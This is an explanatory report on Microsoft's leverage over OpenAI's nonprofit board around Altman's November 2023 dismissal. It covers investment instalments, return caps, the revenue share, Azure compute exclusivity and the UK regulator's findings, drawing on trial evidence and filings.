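# Microsoft's leverage over OpenAI's nonprofit board through computing power, licensing and hiring

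## What OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled and what Microsoft held

OpenAI, the San Francisco developer of the chatbot ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a charity, and its board of directors has controlled the business ever since. Microsoft is the largest investor in that business and for years was its only supplier of computing power. On 17 November 2023 the board exercised its legal right to dismiss OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, without consulting Microsoft. By the night of 21 November the board had agreed to take Altman back and replace most of its own members.

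The board's legal power and its practical weakness both stem from a 2019 reorganisation. OpenAI's founders, among them Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and Elon Musk, wanted to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, for the benefit of the public. By 2017 they doubted that donations could pay for it. A US federal court described what followed in *Elon Musk, et al. v. Samuel Altman, et al.*, a January 2026 order in the suit that Musk, by then a rival, brought against OpenAI and Microsoft. In March 2019 the charity announced a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, which could take investors' money. OpenAI (2019) said it made the change because it expected to spend billions of dollars on staff and on compute, the specialised chips and data centres that AI models need. Investors' returns would be capped, and anything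 above the cap would go to the charity.

The charity then moved its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property into the subsidiary. The board had previously run an organisation that employed its own researchers and owned its own technology, but now it had authority over a company that did both.

### The chain of control in 2023

Three layers separated the directors from the business. The charity, OpenAI, Inc., was at the top. It wholly owned OpenAI GP LLC, which managed the for-profit subsidiary. Microsoft, other investors and employees held their interests at the bottom. In 2023 the subsidiary changed from a limited partnership into a limited liability company, and investors held their stakes through a new holding company, OpenAI Global, LLC, but the charity stayed at the top. The fullest public account of this structure is *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI,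 Inc* (2025), from the UK's merger regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, which spent fifteen months examining whether Microsoft had taken control of OpenAI and read internal documents from both companies.

The charity controlled OpenAI Global through a manager that it owned. The 2023 agreement among OpenAI Global's members put the manager in charge of strategy, management and daily operations, and limited the members' votes to the usual protections for a financial investor. In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, so an investor with enough shares can replace them. An investor in OpenAI Global could not vote out the manager, because the charity owned it, or the charity's directors, because a charity has no shareholders.

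Only the directors could change the board's membership. *Non-profit motives*, an article published during the crisis of November 2023, reports that the charity's bylaws let a majority of directors add or remove members. An investor therefore could not buy seats on the board. But the board also had no outside voters who had chosen it and might support it in a dispute.

Investors and employees agreed in writing that the subsidiary's obligation to OpenAI's Charter, its published statement of principles, came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake. Large purple boxes at the start of the paperwork warned them about this. OpenAI also announced in 2019 that only a minority of the directors could hold a financial interest in the subsidiary at one time, and that those directors could not vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict, including decisions about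 payouts to investors.

The recapitalisation of October 2025 changed much of this. However, the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints the directors of the business and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

### The directors and their duty

Like company directors, directors of a charity owe duties of care and loyalty, but they owe them to the charity's purposes. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review's 2025 survey of AI law, applies this rule to OpenAI. The founding certificate of 2015 described OpenAI's purpose as funding research, development and distribution of AI technology that would benefit the public. By April 2025, the stated purpose was broader. *Not for Private Gain*, an open letter published that month by legal scholars, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees, quotes it as ensuring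 that AGI "benefits all of humanity".

According to the letter, the board had to govern "without regard to whether OpenAI-profit makes any money at all" (OpenAI-profit was the signatories' name for the subsidiary). The signatories were campaigning against a restructuring and had reason to state the duty strongly, but OpenAI had described it in much the same way. In *Testimony of Sam Altman before the US Senate*, from May 2023, Altman listed the nonprofit's full control of the subsidiary among the provisions that kept OpenAI to its mission, and added that the nonprofit's principal beneficiary was humanity and not OpenAI's investors.

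Few parties could enforce the duty. According to the Harvard chapter, usually only a charity's directors and the state attorney general can sue over a breach. For OpenAI that meant the attorneys general of Delaware, where the charity is incorporated, and California, where it holds its assets. The court in *Musk v. Altman* also ruled that Musk could sue as a donor. If the board's decision wiped out the value of Microsoft's stake, Microsoft might have had a claim under some contract, but it could not sue the directors for failing to protect its returns, because they had no duty to do so.

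At the start of November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board had six directors. Three were senior OpenAI executives: Altman; Brockman, the president and board chair; and Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three, whom the regulator counted as independent of OpenAI, were Adam D'Angelo, a co-founder of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University.

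In March 2019 the board had eight members, five of whom did not work for OpenAI. Three of those five (Holden Karnofsky, Reid Hoffman and Shivon Zilis) had since left, and Toner had joined. Altman told the Senate in May 2023 that the board "remains majority independent". Six months later, by the regulator's count, three of its six members were independent.

The board's power was more fragile than the legal documents suggest. A majority of the six directors was four, so the three independent members could not remove anyone without an executive's vote. Sutskever sided with them against Altman, then within days supported Altman's return. Because the independent members needed a senior employee's vote, whatever influenced employees could also influence the board's decisions, and rules about investors' votes could not prevent that.

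### What Microsoft held

By January 2023 Microsoft had committed $13 billion to OpenAI but had received very little formal say in return. It was not a member of the charity and could not appoint a director to the charity, the managing company or the subsidiary. Earlier agreements had allowed it to appoint one director of the charity, but it never did. Its vetoes in the subsidiary were mostly the ordinary protections of a financial investor, though the Competition and Markets Authority blacked out one further right in its published decision at the companies' request. OpenAI decided which models to build and what research to pursue.

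Microsoft's leverage came from its commercial contracts with OpenAI. The most important was the partnership agreement of July 2019, which made Microsoft the exclusive supplier of cloud computing to OpenAI through Azure, the business that rents out Microsoft's data centres. The charity, which the board governed directly, was a party to the agreement, so the exclusivity bound it as well as the subsidiary.

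The two sides amended the partnership agreement in 2021 and 2023, and each time Microsoft put in more money and gained wider rights. After that, Microsoft's rights mostly narrowed. In January 2025 it gave up its exclusive right to supply new computing power in exchange for a right of first refusal, so OpenAI had to offer it each new order before going to a rival. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reported that this right ended with the recapitalisation of October 2025, when OpenAI also committed to spending $250 billion on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft held shares worth about $135 billion after the deal, according to Fortune (2025). Six months later Microsoft (2026) announced that its licence to OpenAI's technology would no longer be exclusive.

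| Date | What the agreement changed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Microsoft supplied compute at a discount; OpenAI named it as a sponsor | *Musk v. Altman* |
| July 2019 | $1 billion investment; exclusive cloud supply; a one-year exclusive licence to commercialise one model | *Musk v. Altman* |
| March 2021 | $2 billion more; additional supercomputers; wider commercial rights | *Musk v. Altman* |
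| January 2023 | $10 billion more; further supercomputers and wider licence rights, in a contract running to 2030 | *Musk v. Altman*; Competition and Markets Authority |
| January 2025 | Right of first refusal replaced exclusivity over new compute, except for the API, the interface through which other firms' software pays to use OpenAI's models | Competition and Markets Authority |
| October 2025 | Microsoft took about 27% of the new public benefit corporation, lost its right of first refusal and kept access to OpenAI's technology to 2032 | Fortune; Transformer |
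| April 2026 | Licence became non-exclusive; OpenAI could sell all its products on any cloud; a total cap now limited its revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Microsoft |

Microsoft's investment grew thirteenfold between 2019 and 2023, but its formal rights over the charity shrank because the 2023 agreements dropped its unused right to appoint a director. Its power would have seemed to decline to anyone who judged it by seats and votes.

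### Formal control and leverage

OpenAI's charity, not Microsoft, had formal control of the company, which is the legal power to appoint and remove the people who run it and to decide its policy. Leverage is the practical ability to make a decision damaging or unworkable for the people who have the formal right to make it. During the crisis, Karen Brenner of New York University's business school told Confino (2023), in *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*, that investors in OpenAI had little say in its governance, "but they have a lot to say because they provide the capital".

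Some of the people involved had noticed years earlier that Microsoft's influence over OpenAI exceeded its formal control. In September 2020, when Microsoft had made only its first investment, Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". Notes from a meeting of Microsoft executives the following month contain the phrase "we are effectively owning"; the court presumed that the missing object was OpenAI. The fragment is weak evidence, but it is an odd phrase for a company with no vote on the board. In February 2022, Altman shared with Microsoft a plan to restructure OpenAI. One of its aims was to remove the nonprofit from "formal control".

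*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* offers an explanation for why a structure designed to resist investors gave way to one. OpenAI's designers expected the threat to come from shareholders, so they removed shareholders' power to vote and sue. But OpenAI also needed scarce engineers and a great deal of compute, and as a young company it could not pay for either in cash alone, so it paid partly with a share of future profits. Employees and Microsoft therefore wanted profit as much as any shareholder would, and they could also cripple the company by withdrawing what they supplied. The chapter calls such parties "superstakeholders".

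This account is persuasive about why the board was vulnerable. It is weaker on what happened in November 2023, where the chapter's explanation is explicitly speculative. It also puts Microsoft and the staff on the same side, which was true that week but may not always be.

Microsoft had several ways to apply pressure. OpenAI relied on Microsoft's money and would need more. It also ran on Microsoft's compute, and Confino called the possibility of withholding this an even bigger trump card than pulling future funding. The licence let Microsoft sell products built on OpenAI's technology, and related contract terms gave it influence over some of OpenAI's deals with other firms. Microsoft could also hire OpenAI's staff. The board could dismiss the chief executive but could not make employees stay, and few other employers could have taken in hundreds of AI researchers at once and given them the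 chips to continue their work. Microsoft could also express views on who should sit on the board, and people might heed them whether or not any contract required it.

Microsoft's veto over changes to OpenAI's structure was a formal right, but it only let Microsoft refuse such changes. Microsoft could not use it to put anyone in charge of OpenAI or set the company's policy, and it had nothing to do with dismissing a chief executive. The veto belongs with leverage because its value lay in what OpenAI might concede to get Microsoft's signature.

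Microsoft's computing power, licensing rights and ability to hire OpenAI's staff affected what the directors could do once they had to run the company without Altman, but could not have stopped the vote on 17 November. Putting pressure on the board also carried risks for Microsoft, whose shares fell when news of the dismissal broke. It had been building OpenAI's models into its search engine and office software, so cutting off OpenAI's servers would have damaged both its own products and OpenAI, in which it had invested $13 billion.

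## Microsoft's money: instalments, return caps and revenue targets

Microsoft committed its $13 billion in three agreements, each with its own cap on Microsoft's returns from the for-profit subsidiary, and added a smaller sum in late 2024. The judge in *Musk v. Altman* listed the amounts in her order.

| Date | Investment | Cap on Microsoft's return | Cap as a multiple of the investment |
|---|---|---|---|
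| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion, rising 20% a year from January 2025 | 6 at first |
| Late 2024 | $750 million | None stated in the order | |

The three caps add up to $92 billion. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, gave its directors the same figure in a January 2023 memo. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo questioned Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, about the memo at the trial in May 2026. According to the technology news site GeekWire, the 20% annual rise appeared in a footnote.

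### How high the caps were

The annual rise in the cap makes a significant difference. The table below assumes that the first rise took effect in January 2025, that each later rise applied to the previous year's cap, and that Microsoft received no payouts in the meantime. It leaves out a further adjustment for inflation, which *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) mentions without giving a rate.

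| Year | Cap on the $10 billion investment | All three caps together |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 and 2024 | $60.0 billion | $92.0 billion |
| 2025 | $72.0 billion | $104.0 billion |
| 2026 | $86.4 billion | $118.4 billion |
| 2027 | $103.7 billion | $135.7 billion |
| 2028 | $124.4 billion | $156.4 billion |
| 2029 | $149.3 billion | $181.3 billion |
| 2030 | $179.2 billion | $211.2 billion |

By 2030 the cap on the last investment would have tripled, to almost 18 times what Microsoft put in. If each rise had instead been a flat 20% of the original $60 billion, the cap would be $132 billion in 2030. Compounding fits the trial evidence better. Molo told the court that the rises would have more than doubled Microsoft's return in less than four years. Four compound rises multiply a sum by 2.07, while four flat rises multiply it by 1.8. Molo applied the rises to the whole $92 billion, which would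 give about $275 billion in 2030. The judge said they applied to the 2023 investment alone, and the table uses that basis.

Only the January 2025 rise ever took effect, because the recapitalisation that October removed the caps.

On 14 July 2019 Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, wrote to Nadella and other executives that the first cap was "larger than 90% of public companies", presumably meaning their market value, and that she was "not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". Her email is among more than 200 court documents that GeekWire reviewed in early 2026. Hood also expected that, if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would earn far more from Azure than from any capped return. The caps applied only to what Microsoft received as an investor, so they did not limit what OpenAI might pay it as a customer.

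Hood's view of the cap was reasonable in 2019, when OpenAI had almost nothing to sell, but less so by 2025. The combined caps then limited Microsoft's return to about eight times its $13 billion, or $104 billion. Its new, uncapped shares were worth about $135 billion, and on the earnings call for the quarter to September Microsoft told investors that it had "roughly 10Xed our investment". The comparison is rough because it sets a current market price against a limit on future payouts, but by then Microsoft probably had something to gain from the removal of the caps.

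### The charity at the end of the queue

The charity received what remained after investors had been paid up to their caps, so higher caps left it less money. An OpenAI representative testified that the subsidiary's total cap was "north of $250 billion". David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who appeared as an expert for Musk, put the figure at $275 billion under the 2023 terms, the amount OpenAI had to make to meet the targets of everyone with a stake.

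The charity's own target was only $6.08 billion, about 2.2% of that total, while Microsoft's $92 billion was a third. According to Schizer, the charity's figure came from valuing the intellectual property it had contributed at $60.8 million. Its target was therefore 100 times its contribution, a far better multiple than Microsoft ever had, but the amount was small because the agreement valued that contribution so low.

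If the subsidiary had distributed $50 billion in proportion to these targets, Microsoft would have received about $16.7 billion and the charity about $1.1 billion. The charity would have received large sums only after distributions passed $275 billion, and every annual increase raised that threshold. Schizer told the court that the increases came at the expense of the charity's residual. When Microsoft's cap rose by $12 billion in January 2025, the charity stood to receive $12 billion less if OpenAI ever earned enough to pass the threshold.

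The charity could not expect much money until Microsoft and the other investors had received theirs, and a board that held back a profitable product on safety grounds would delay both. But the charity arguably had little financial reason to protect ordinary profits, since it had so little to gain from them, and this may have made it easier to dismiss a commercially successful chief executive. It is unclear from the caps alone which way a director would lean.

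### Why unpaid money gave more leverage

Microsoft paid its $13 billion commitment over several years. On 18 November 2023, the day after the board dismissed Altman, Albergotti (2023) reported in *OpenAI has received just a fraction of Microsoft's $10 billion investment* that Microsoft had sent OpenAI only a fraction of the latest $10 billion. The agreement divided the money into instalments, and a significant portion was cloud computing instead of cash. The sources were unnamed people familiar with the agreement, but Microsoft's later filings fit their account. Windows Central's *Microsoft obscures OpenAI's $11.5 billion loss last quarter* quotes one showing that Microsoft had funded $11.6 billion of the $13 billion by 30 September 2025, with about $1.4 billion still to come more than two and a half years after the last of the three agreements.

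When OpenAI's board weighs a decision that Microsoft will dislike, an instalment due next quarter should affect its choice, because Microsoft can still delay, withhold or try to renegotiate that payment. Money that OpenAI has already received should not affect the choice, because OpenAI keeps it either way. Past spending can even weaken an investor's bargaining position, because the investor has more to lose if the company collapses.

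Even a late instalment could harm OpenAI, which was hiring quickly and had rising expenses. Cloud credit made OpenAI more dependent on Microsoft, since it could not be used to pay salaries or spent with another supplier. OpenAI also had no other cloud supplier under the exclusivity terms.

How Microsoft could lawfully have used this leverage depends on the conditions attached to each instalment, which the companies have not published. If Microsoft owed the money regardless of who ran OpenAI, withholding it would have been a breach of contract. Even then, the directors would have had limited protection, because OpenAI might have run short of cash or compute long before a court ruled. Albergotti reported that it was unclear whether the sudden dismissal had itself violated the contract.

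None of the documents GeekWire described contains a threat to stop the payments. On 18 November OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff that Microsoft "remains fully committed to our partnership". The instalments suggest that Microsoft could have used the payments as leverage, but there is no sign that it did so during the crisis.

### The revenue target of 2022

Better evidence of pressure comes from the year before, when the whole $10 billion was still a prospect. According to notes made at the time by Mira Murati, then OpenAI's vice-president of applied AI and partnerships, the goal that people inside the company cited most in 2022 was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that Nadella and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said OpenAI must reach it to justify the next investment. Murati said in her deposition that Altman had told her the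 target was important for keeping Microsoft's money coming. OpenAI then expanded its sales and marketing staff and built up its business with corporate customers.

Microsoft probably wanted proof that OpenAI could sell something, rather than the money itself, since the target was only a hundredth of the $10 billion investment under discussion. Any investor might ask for such proof before committing that much. The account is second-hand, because Murati was recording what Altman said that Nadella and Scott had said, and a chief executive who wants his staff to sell may well overstate an investor's demands. GeekWire notes that the exhibits are a partial record, chosen to support Musk's case. Still, Murati wrote her notes at the time, and OpenAI did change its business in the way the target implied.

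Microsoft did not always have to push OpenAI for concessions. In February 2021, while the two companies were negotiating the second investment, Altman emailed Microsoft's team that OpenAI was "happy to move significantly from the term sheet", the outline of the deal. He wanted to earn Microsoft "a bunch of money as quickly as we can", and hoped that it would be keen to invest again soon. The companies closed the deal the next month. It capped Microsoft's return at six times the investment, well below the 2019 multiple, so any concessions Altman made may have been in Microsoft's commercial rights, which the deal widened.

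Nadella took a close interest in sales once ChatGPT was popular. In mid-January 2023 he texted Altman to ask when OpenAI would start charging for it. Altman replied that OpenAI hoped to be ready by the end of the month but could be flexible, and that the only real reason to rush was a shortage of computing capacity. He asked whether Nadella had a preference. "Overall getting this in place sooner is best," Nadella answered. Two weeks later, before the subscription had launched, he asked how many subscribers OpenAI had added.

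In all of this, either Microsoft was pressing OpenAI's management or management was eager to please Microsoft. Altman sent or received all of these messages, and GeekWire describes no similar approach to the independent directors. Those directors knew little about the company's commercial plans. Toner and McCauley were not told in advance about ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and found out from screenshots on social media. Toner testified that she was "used to the board not being very informed".

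If the independent directors learned of Microsoft's conditions at all, it was probably from Altman, who wanted the deal. Management's efforts to meet the conditions changed the company the board controlled. By November 2023 OpenAI had a sales operation, paying subscribers and plans that relied on Microsoft's remaining instalments. To make revenue a lower priority, the board would have had to undo much of this while working with the executives who had spent two years building it.

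### The revenue share

Besides its capped return, Microsoft received a share of OpenAI's revenue, reportedly 20%, and paid OpenAI a share of what it earned from OpenAI's technology. Unlike the capped return, OpenAI owes Microsoft the revenue share even in a year when it makes no profit. This matters because OpenAI has had heavy losses. Windows Central inferred from Microsoft's accounts that OpenAI might have lost $11.5 billion in the quarter to September 2025.

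Microsoft's executives said on the earnings call that, under the October 2025 terms, OpenAI's revenue-share payments would continue "until AGI or through 2030". A finding that OpenAI had built AGI could have ended them early. The two companies changed the terms in April 2026. According to their announcement, Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of revenue. OpenAI's payments continue through 2030 at the same percentage, regardless of its technological progress, up to a total cap.

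The announcement left out the size of the cap. Reuters' *OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue-sharing at $38 billion, The Information reports* (2026) cites the news site The Information, which got the figure from one person with knowledge of the arrangement. At a 20% share, OpenAI would reach the cap after $190 billion in revenue. Its revenue was a little over $20 billion in 2025. Assuming that earlier payments do not count towards the cap, OpenAI would reach it before the end of 2030 only if revenue averaged roughly $40 billion a year from the date of the amendment. The amendment limited what OpenAI would owe if it grew quickly, and removed the risk to Microsoft that a declaration of AGI would end the payments.

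By then the money flowing from OpenAI to Microsoft had outgrown the original investment. In the year to June 2026 Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI, including the revenue share, was $24.1 billion, according to the Microsoft annual filing cited in *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026). At the end of that year OpenAI also owed Microsoft $6.0 billion in unpaid bills. In the next quarter Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI reached $10 billion, about 11% of its total revenue and more than it made from Xbox, according to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026). Microsoft does not disclose how much of this revenue is profit, but the figures bear out Hood's expectation that the big sums would come from OpenAI as a customer. Microsoft would now lose a lot of revenue if the relationship broke down.

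### Microsoft's defence

Nadella said at trial that the returns were a reward for risk. When Molo displayed the $92 billion figure, Nadella replied that he should write "'92,' or 'zero' or 'negative!'". He said that Microsoft had taken the risk when nobody else would fund the laboratory, and had diverted scarce computing power from its own AI teams to do so. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft deals executive, testified that the company's spending on the partnership would exceed $100 billion by June 2026, including data centres that it had to build before OpenAI paid to use them, according to Miami Herald's *Microsoft spent over $100 billion on OpenAI partnership* (2026). In recorded testimony, Wetter put Microsoft's total revenue from the relationship at about $9.5 billion, according to Quartz (2026). That figure must cover an earlier period or a narrower set of payments, given the $24.1 billion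 in the annual filing.

The claim about risk is strong for 2019. Two years earlier, Microsoft's executives had refused a large computing project for OpenAI because of its cost, and Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, wanted the company to develop AI itself. Other investors joined the 2019 round but contributed less than $180 million in total, while Microsoft's $1 billion made up 85% of the limited partners' contributions. The claim is weaker for January 2023, when ChatGPT was on its way to 100 million users and other investors would surely have been interested. But by then OpenAI had promised its cloud business to Azure, so a rival cloud company could not have offered the same mix of cash and compute.

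Even if Nadella was right about the risk, that would only justify Microsoft's returns. It would not reduce Microsoft's leverage, because a laboratory that nobody else will fund cannot turn to another investor when it dislikes the terms.

Nadella also argued that the charity had done well out of the partnership, testifying that "if the pie became larger, obviously the nonprofit would benefit as well" (Gulf News, *Microsoft boss 'proud' of profit-making OpenAI investment*, 2026). The charity's 26% stake was by then worth nearly $200 billion, more than 30 times its fixed target under the 2023 terms. Under cross-examination, Nadella acknowledged that he knew of no full-time employees at the charity before March 2026, and of no grants or research it had produced. This is a fair criticism of how the charity had used its position, but it doesn't make the stake less valuable.

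It is harder to compare the value of the charity's shares with what it gave up. OpenAI was valued at $852 billion in March 2026. If the subsidiary had distributed that much under the 2023 terms, the $275 billion in targets would have come first, or $396 billion if every target had risen by 20% in both 2025 and 2026. Either way, more than $450 billion would have been left for the charity, over twice the value of its shares. This calculation leaves out investors who arrived after 2023 and treats a valuation as cash. It also assumes OpenAI could have reached the same valuation with the caps in place, which is doubtful, because a large financing led by the Japanese investor SoftBank depended on the recapitalisation.

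## Exclusive supply of computing power through Azure

Microsoft provided part of its investment in OpenAI as Azure credit, and from July 2019 to January 2025 OpenAI could not buy compute anywhere else without Microsoft's consent. This gave Microsoft more leverage than it would have had as an investor alone. After a break with Microsoft, OpenAI would have had to find replacement machines, move its software onto them and keep its products running in the meantime, as well as look for another investor.

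### Why changing supplier is slow

OpenAI rents nearly all of its hardware. It measures its computing capacity by the electrical power its machines can draw, and has disclosed about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's 2025 hardware had the computing power of 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips and could draw as much electricity as 1.5 million American homes.

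Few companies own enough chips to take on a customer like OpenAI. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and Google and Meta have their own AI laboratories to supply. Training also needs large numbers of chips networked together to work in parallel, so spare machines scattered across several clouds are a poor substitute.

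A cloud provider willing to supply an AI developer may have no computing power available to rent. In late 2023, around the time OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, AI developers reported waiting months for chips from the major clouds. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission, quotes one developer who said it was "literally not possible to get access" without an existing contract or payment in advance.

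New data centres take longer still. In November 2026 TensorWave, a small cloud company, agreed to supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts for six years, according to *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026). TensorWave had 35 megawatts installed at the time. It expected to deliver the first new capacity in 2027 and to run more than 450 megawatts by early 2028, according to *TensorWave's 457 MW Is About 8% of the OpenAI-AMD Plan* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026).

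Short-term computing power also costs much more. In *Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compared contracts that data-centre companies had disclosed. Buyers who committed for three to six months paid about $40 million a year per megawatt, while those with five-year contracts paid between $9.7 million and $18.7 million. At the short-term price, replacing all 1.9 gigawatts of OpenAI's capacity would cost $76 billion a year, compared with the roughly $50 billion it had committed to spending on compute in all of 2026. The sum is hypothetical, because nobody has that much idle capacity, but it gives an idea of the extra cost of leaving suddenly.

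Software adds to the delay. Microsoft built a supercomputer specifically to train OpenAI's models, and the FTC staff thought other developers might struggle to adapt their own models to its design. That specialization presumably also makes it harder for OpenAI to leave, since its engineers would have to retune training code they wrote for that machine. This is probably the smallest obstacle, because OpenAI mostly uses Nvidia chips, which other clouds also rent out.

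Live products are harder to move to new servers than training runs. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to serving users, and the rest went to research and training. Researchers can pause a training run while they change machines, but ChatGPT needs capacity at all hours. To move it without an interruption, OpenAI would have to pay for the old and new servers at the same time.

### How Azure became the only supplier

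OpenAI once changed its cloud supplier in about three months. In the summer of 2016 it ran its research on Amazon Web Services, under a contract that gave it $50 million of computing for $10 million and was due for renewal that September. In late August Altman told Musk that he had negotiated a "$50 million compute donation" from Microsoft over three years. He complained about Amazon's terms, especially the marketing it wanted from OpenAI, and thought Amazon's technology "wasn't that good". By November OpenAI had named Azure as its primary cloud, according to court exhibits reviewed by GeekWire.

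The move was easy partly because it was small, with Microsoft's offer worth less than $17 million a year. By 2025 OpenAI's annual cloud bill had reportedly reached $16.3 billion, about a thousand times as much (Epoch AI, *AI Chip Users Documentation*, 2026).

The word "primary" also left OpenAI free to buy computing power elsewhere. In June 2017 Musk asked Nadella for 10,000 servers with Nvidia's latest chips, so that OpenAI could train a system to beat the best human players of the video game Dota 2. Altman made a formal pitch in August. Jason Zander, a Microsoft cloud executive, told Nadella that the cost "frankly makes it a non-starter". He saw the publicity value for Azure, but would not "take a complete bath to do it". Microsoft declined, and OpenAI took the project to Google.

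For a while, Microsoft worried that OpenAI would leave for Amazon. In January 2018 a Microsoft executive noted that OpenAI's people had been visiting the Seattle area, where Amazon has its headquarters. Scott, Microsoft's technology chief, complained that OpenAI treated his company "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs", meaning interchangeable chips. He feared that OpenAI would "storm off to Amazon in a huff" and criticise Azure as it left. Its freedom to leave gave OpenAI some bargaining power, but not enough to make Microsoft pay for OpenAI's Dota 2 project.

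OpenAI gave up the freedom to use other cloud suppliers in the partnership agreement of July 2019, which made Microsoft the sole cloud supplier to both the subsidiary and the charity in return for $1 billion. In June, Scott had written to Nadella and Gates that he "got very, very worried" when he examined how far Microsoft lagged behind Google in training models. Nadella forwarded the email to Hood to explain why he wanted the investment and why Microsoft's infrastructure staff would deliver what it required.

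This was a sensible trade for OpenAI in 2019, because Microsoft was now willing to build machines for its research. But if Microsoft refused again, as it had over Dota 2, OpenAI could no longer simply go to Google.

The 2023 version of the agreement bound both companies more tightly. Microsoft had to build and deliver a series of supercomputers, and OpenAI had to buy them. OpenAI also had to run its commercial products and its API on Azure. Microsoft could not lawfully refuse to supply machines it had already promised. By 2024, however, OpenAI needed Microsoft to agree to supply more, and the companies had to negotiate additional compute agreements. The Competition and Markets Authority redacted the reason from its published decision.

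### How the shortage gave Microsoft leverage

OpenAI's demand for computing power first publicly outgrew its supply after the launch of ChatGPT. At the end of January 2023, Altman told Nadella that the service had reached its limit of 6 million daily users and had turned away 50 million people who tried to sign up. OpenAI's total capacity then tripled in both 2024 and 2025, so Microsoft had to keep finding far more computing power than it had supplied the year before.

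Microsoft decided how much computing capacity to build and who would get it. It also rented chips to other customers and ran its own AI products, so any chips it gave to OpenAI were unavailable for those uses. In July 2024, its executives told investors that "we are constrained on AI capacity".

Under exclusivity, OpenAI needed Microsoft's permission to buy from another supplier if Azure could not meet an order. Peters reported in *OpenAI to use Oracle's chips for more AI compute* that in June 2024 Microsoft extended the Azure platform onto machines owned by Oracle so that OpenAI could use them. OpenAI got more capacity but remained Microsoft's customer. Complaints continued, and the FTC staff cite an October 2024 article in The Information. According to its headline, OpenAI's leaders thought Microsoft was too slow to supply servers.

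OpenAI had to ration computing power while Microsoft decided whether to supply more. A shortage of servers could delay a product, limit how many people used it or take machines away from research. Deals with companies that kept their systems on Amazon's or Google's cloud could also stall, because those companies might want OpenAI's models there and OpenAI could offer them only on Azure.

Microsoft could therefore put pressure on OpenAI without threatening to switch anything off. Cutting off servers that OpenAI was already using would probably have breached the contract. Building fewer new data centres or delaying a waiver carried much less risk. OpenAI would also find it hard to prove that such a delay was deliberate.

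Slow delivery is weak evidence that Microsoft was using compute to influence OpenAI, because a genuine shortage would have looked much the same, and Azure did have one. *Microsoft forced to turn to AWS to boost GitHub cloud capacity* (Hale, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Microsoft turned to AWS for extra capacity for GitHub, its service for software developers. Microsoft's internal documents are more informative.

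### What the UK regulator found

The Competition and Markets Authority read those documents and concluded that Microsoft could exert "significant pressure" on OpenAI by controlling its compute. It thought this pressure might weaken OpenAI's incentive to act independently. Much of the supporting evidence is blacked out in the published decision.

Microsoft's senior management prepared one of the documents, a strategy paper, on 25 August 2023, twelve weeks before the board dismissed Altman. According to the authority, the paper indicates that Microsoft "is in a position to" do something to OpenAI's supply of compute, but the verb is blacked out. It could be "restrict" or "increase", though a word like "restrict" is more likely because the authority lists the paper as evidence of pressure. The decision also cites the paper when discussing Microsoft's influence as OpenAI's largest funder, but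 there it removes the option that the managers were considering.

If that reading is right, Microsoft's leaders had thought about compute as a source of bargaining power before the crisis. But nothing in the public text shows that they carried out the plan in the strategy paper.

The authority was more definite about effects. It found that Microsoft's conduct, the details of which it again redacted, had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and services and to work with some companies that used other clouds. It cites a Microsoft document from July 2023 and a message between OpenAI executives from August 2024. This is the strongest public evidence that OpenAI lost business because of Azure's exclusivity, but it does not show whether Microsoft meant to hold OpenAI back or simply enforced a contract that both companies had signed.

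OpenAI told the authority about several other ways Microsoft could apply pressure through compute, all of which are redacted, and the authority accepted them. OpenAI's account deserves some caution because it had changed. In December 2023 it said that Microsoft could not exert even material influence over it. By September 2024, when it wanted looser terms, it was giving the authority examples of how Microsoft had used its leverage. A customer renegotiating a contract has good reason to stress its dependence, but the authority also had Microsoft's own documents, which are harder to discount.

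The companies had relaxed the exclusivity by the time of the decision in March 2025. The authority still concluded that Microsoft could use compute to exert "a high degree of influence" over OpenAI, but its overall verdict was that this influence fell short of control.

### A guaranteed order in place of exclusivity

Microsoft's exclusive right to supply new compute first changed on 21 January 2025, when a right of first refusal replaced it. OpenAI could buy elsewhere any capacity Microsoft chose not to supply, but could not use that capacity for its API. Microsoft (2025) also announced that it had "approved" OpenAI's plans to build additional capacity, mainly for research and training. In exchange, OpenAI made a large new Azure commitment, whose value Microsoft did not disclose.

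The approval allowed for Stargate, a company OpenAI announced the same day with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX. Stargate planned to spend an initial $100 billion on data centres for OpenAI in the United States. OpenAI could now train its models on machines that Microsoft did not own. But it still had to use Azure to run the API, through which other businesses paid to use those models, so Microsoft kept control of the computing power for that product.

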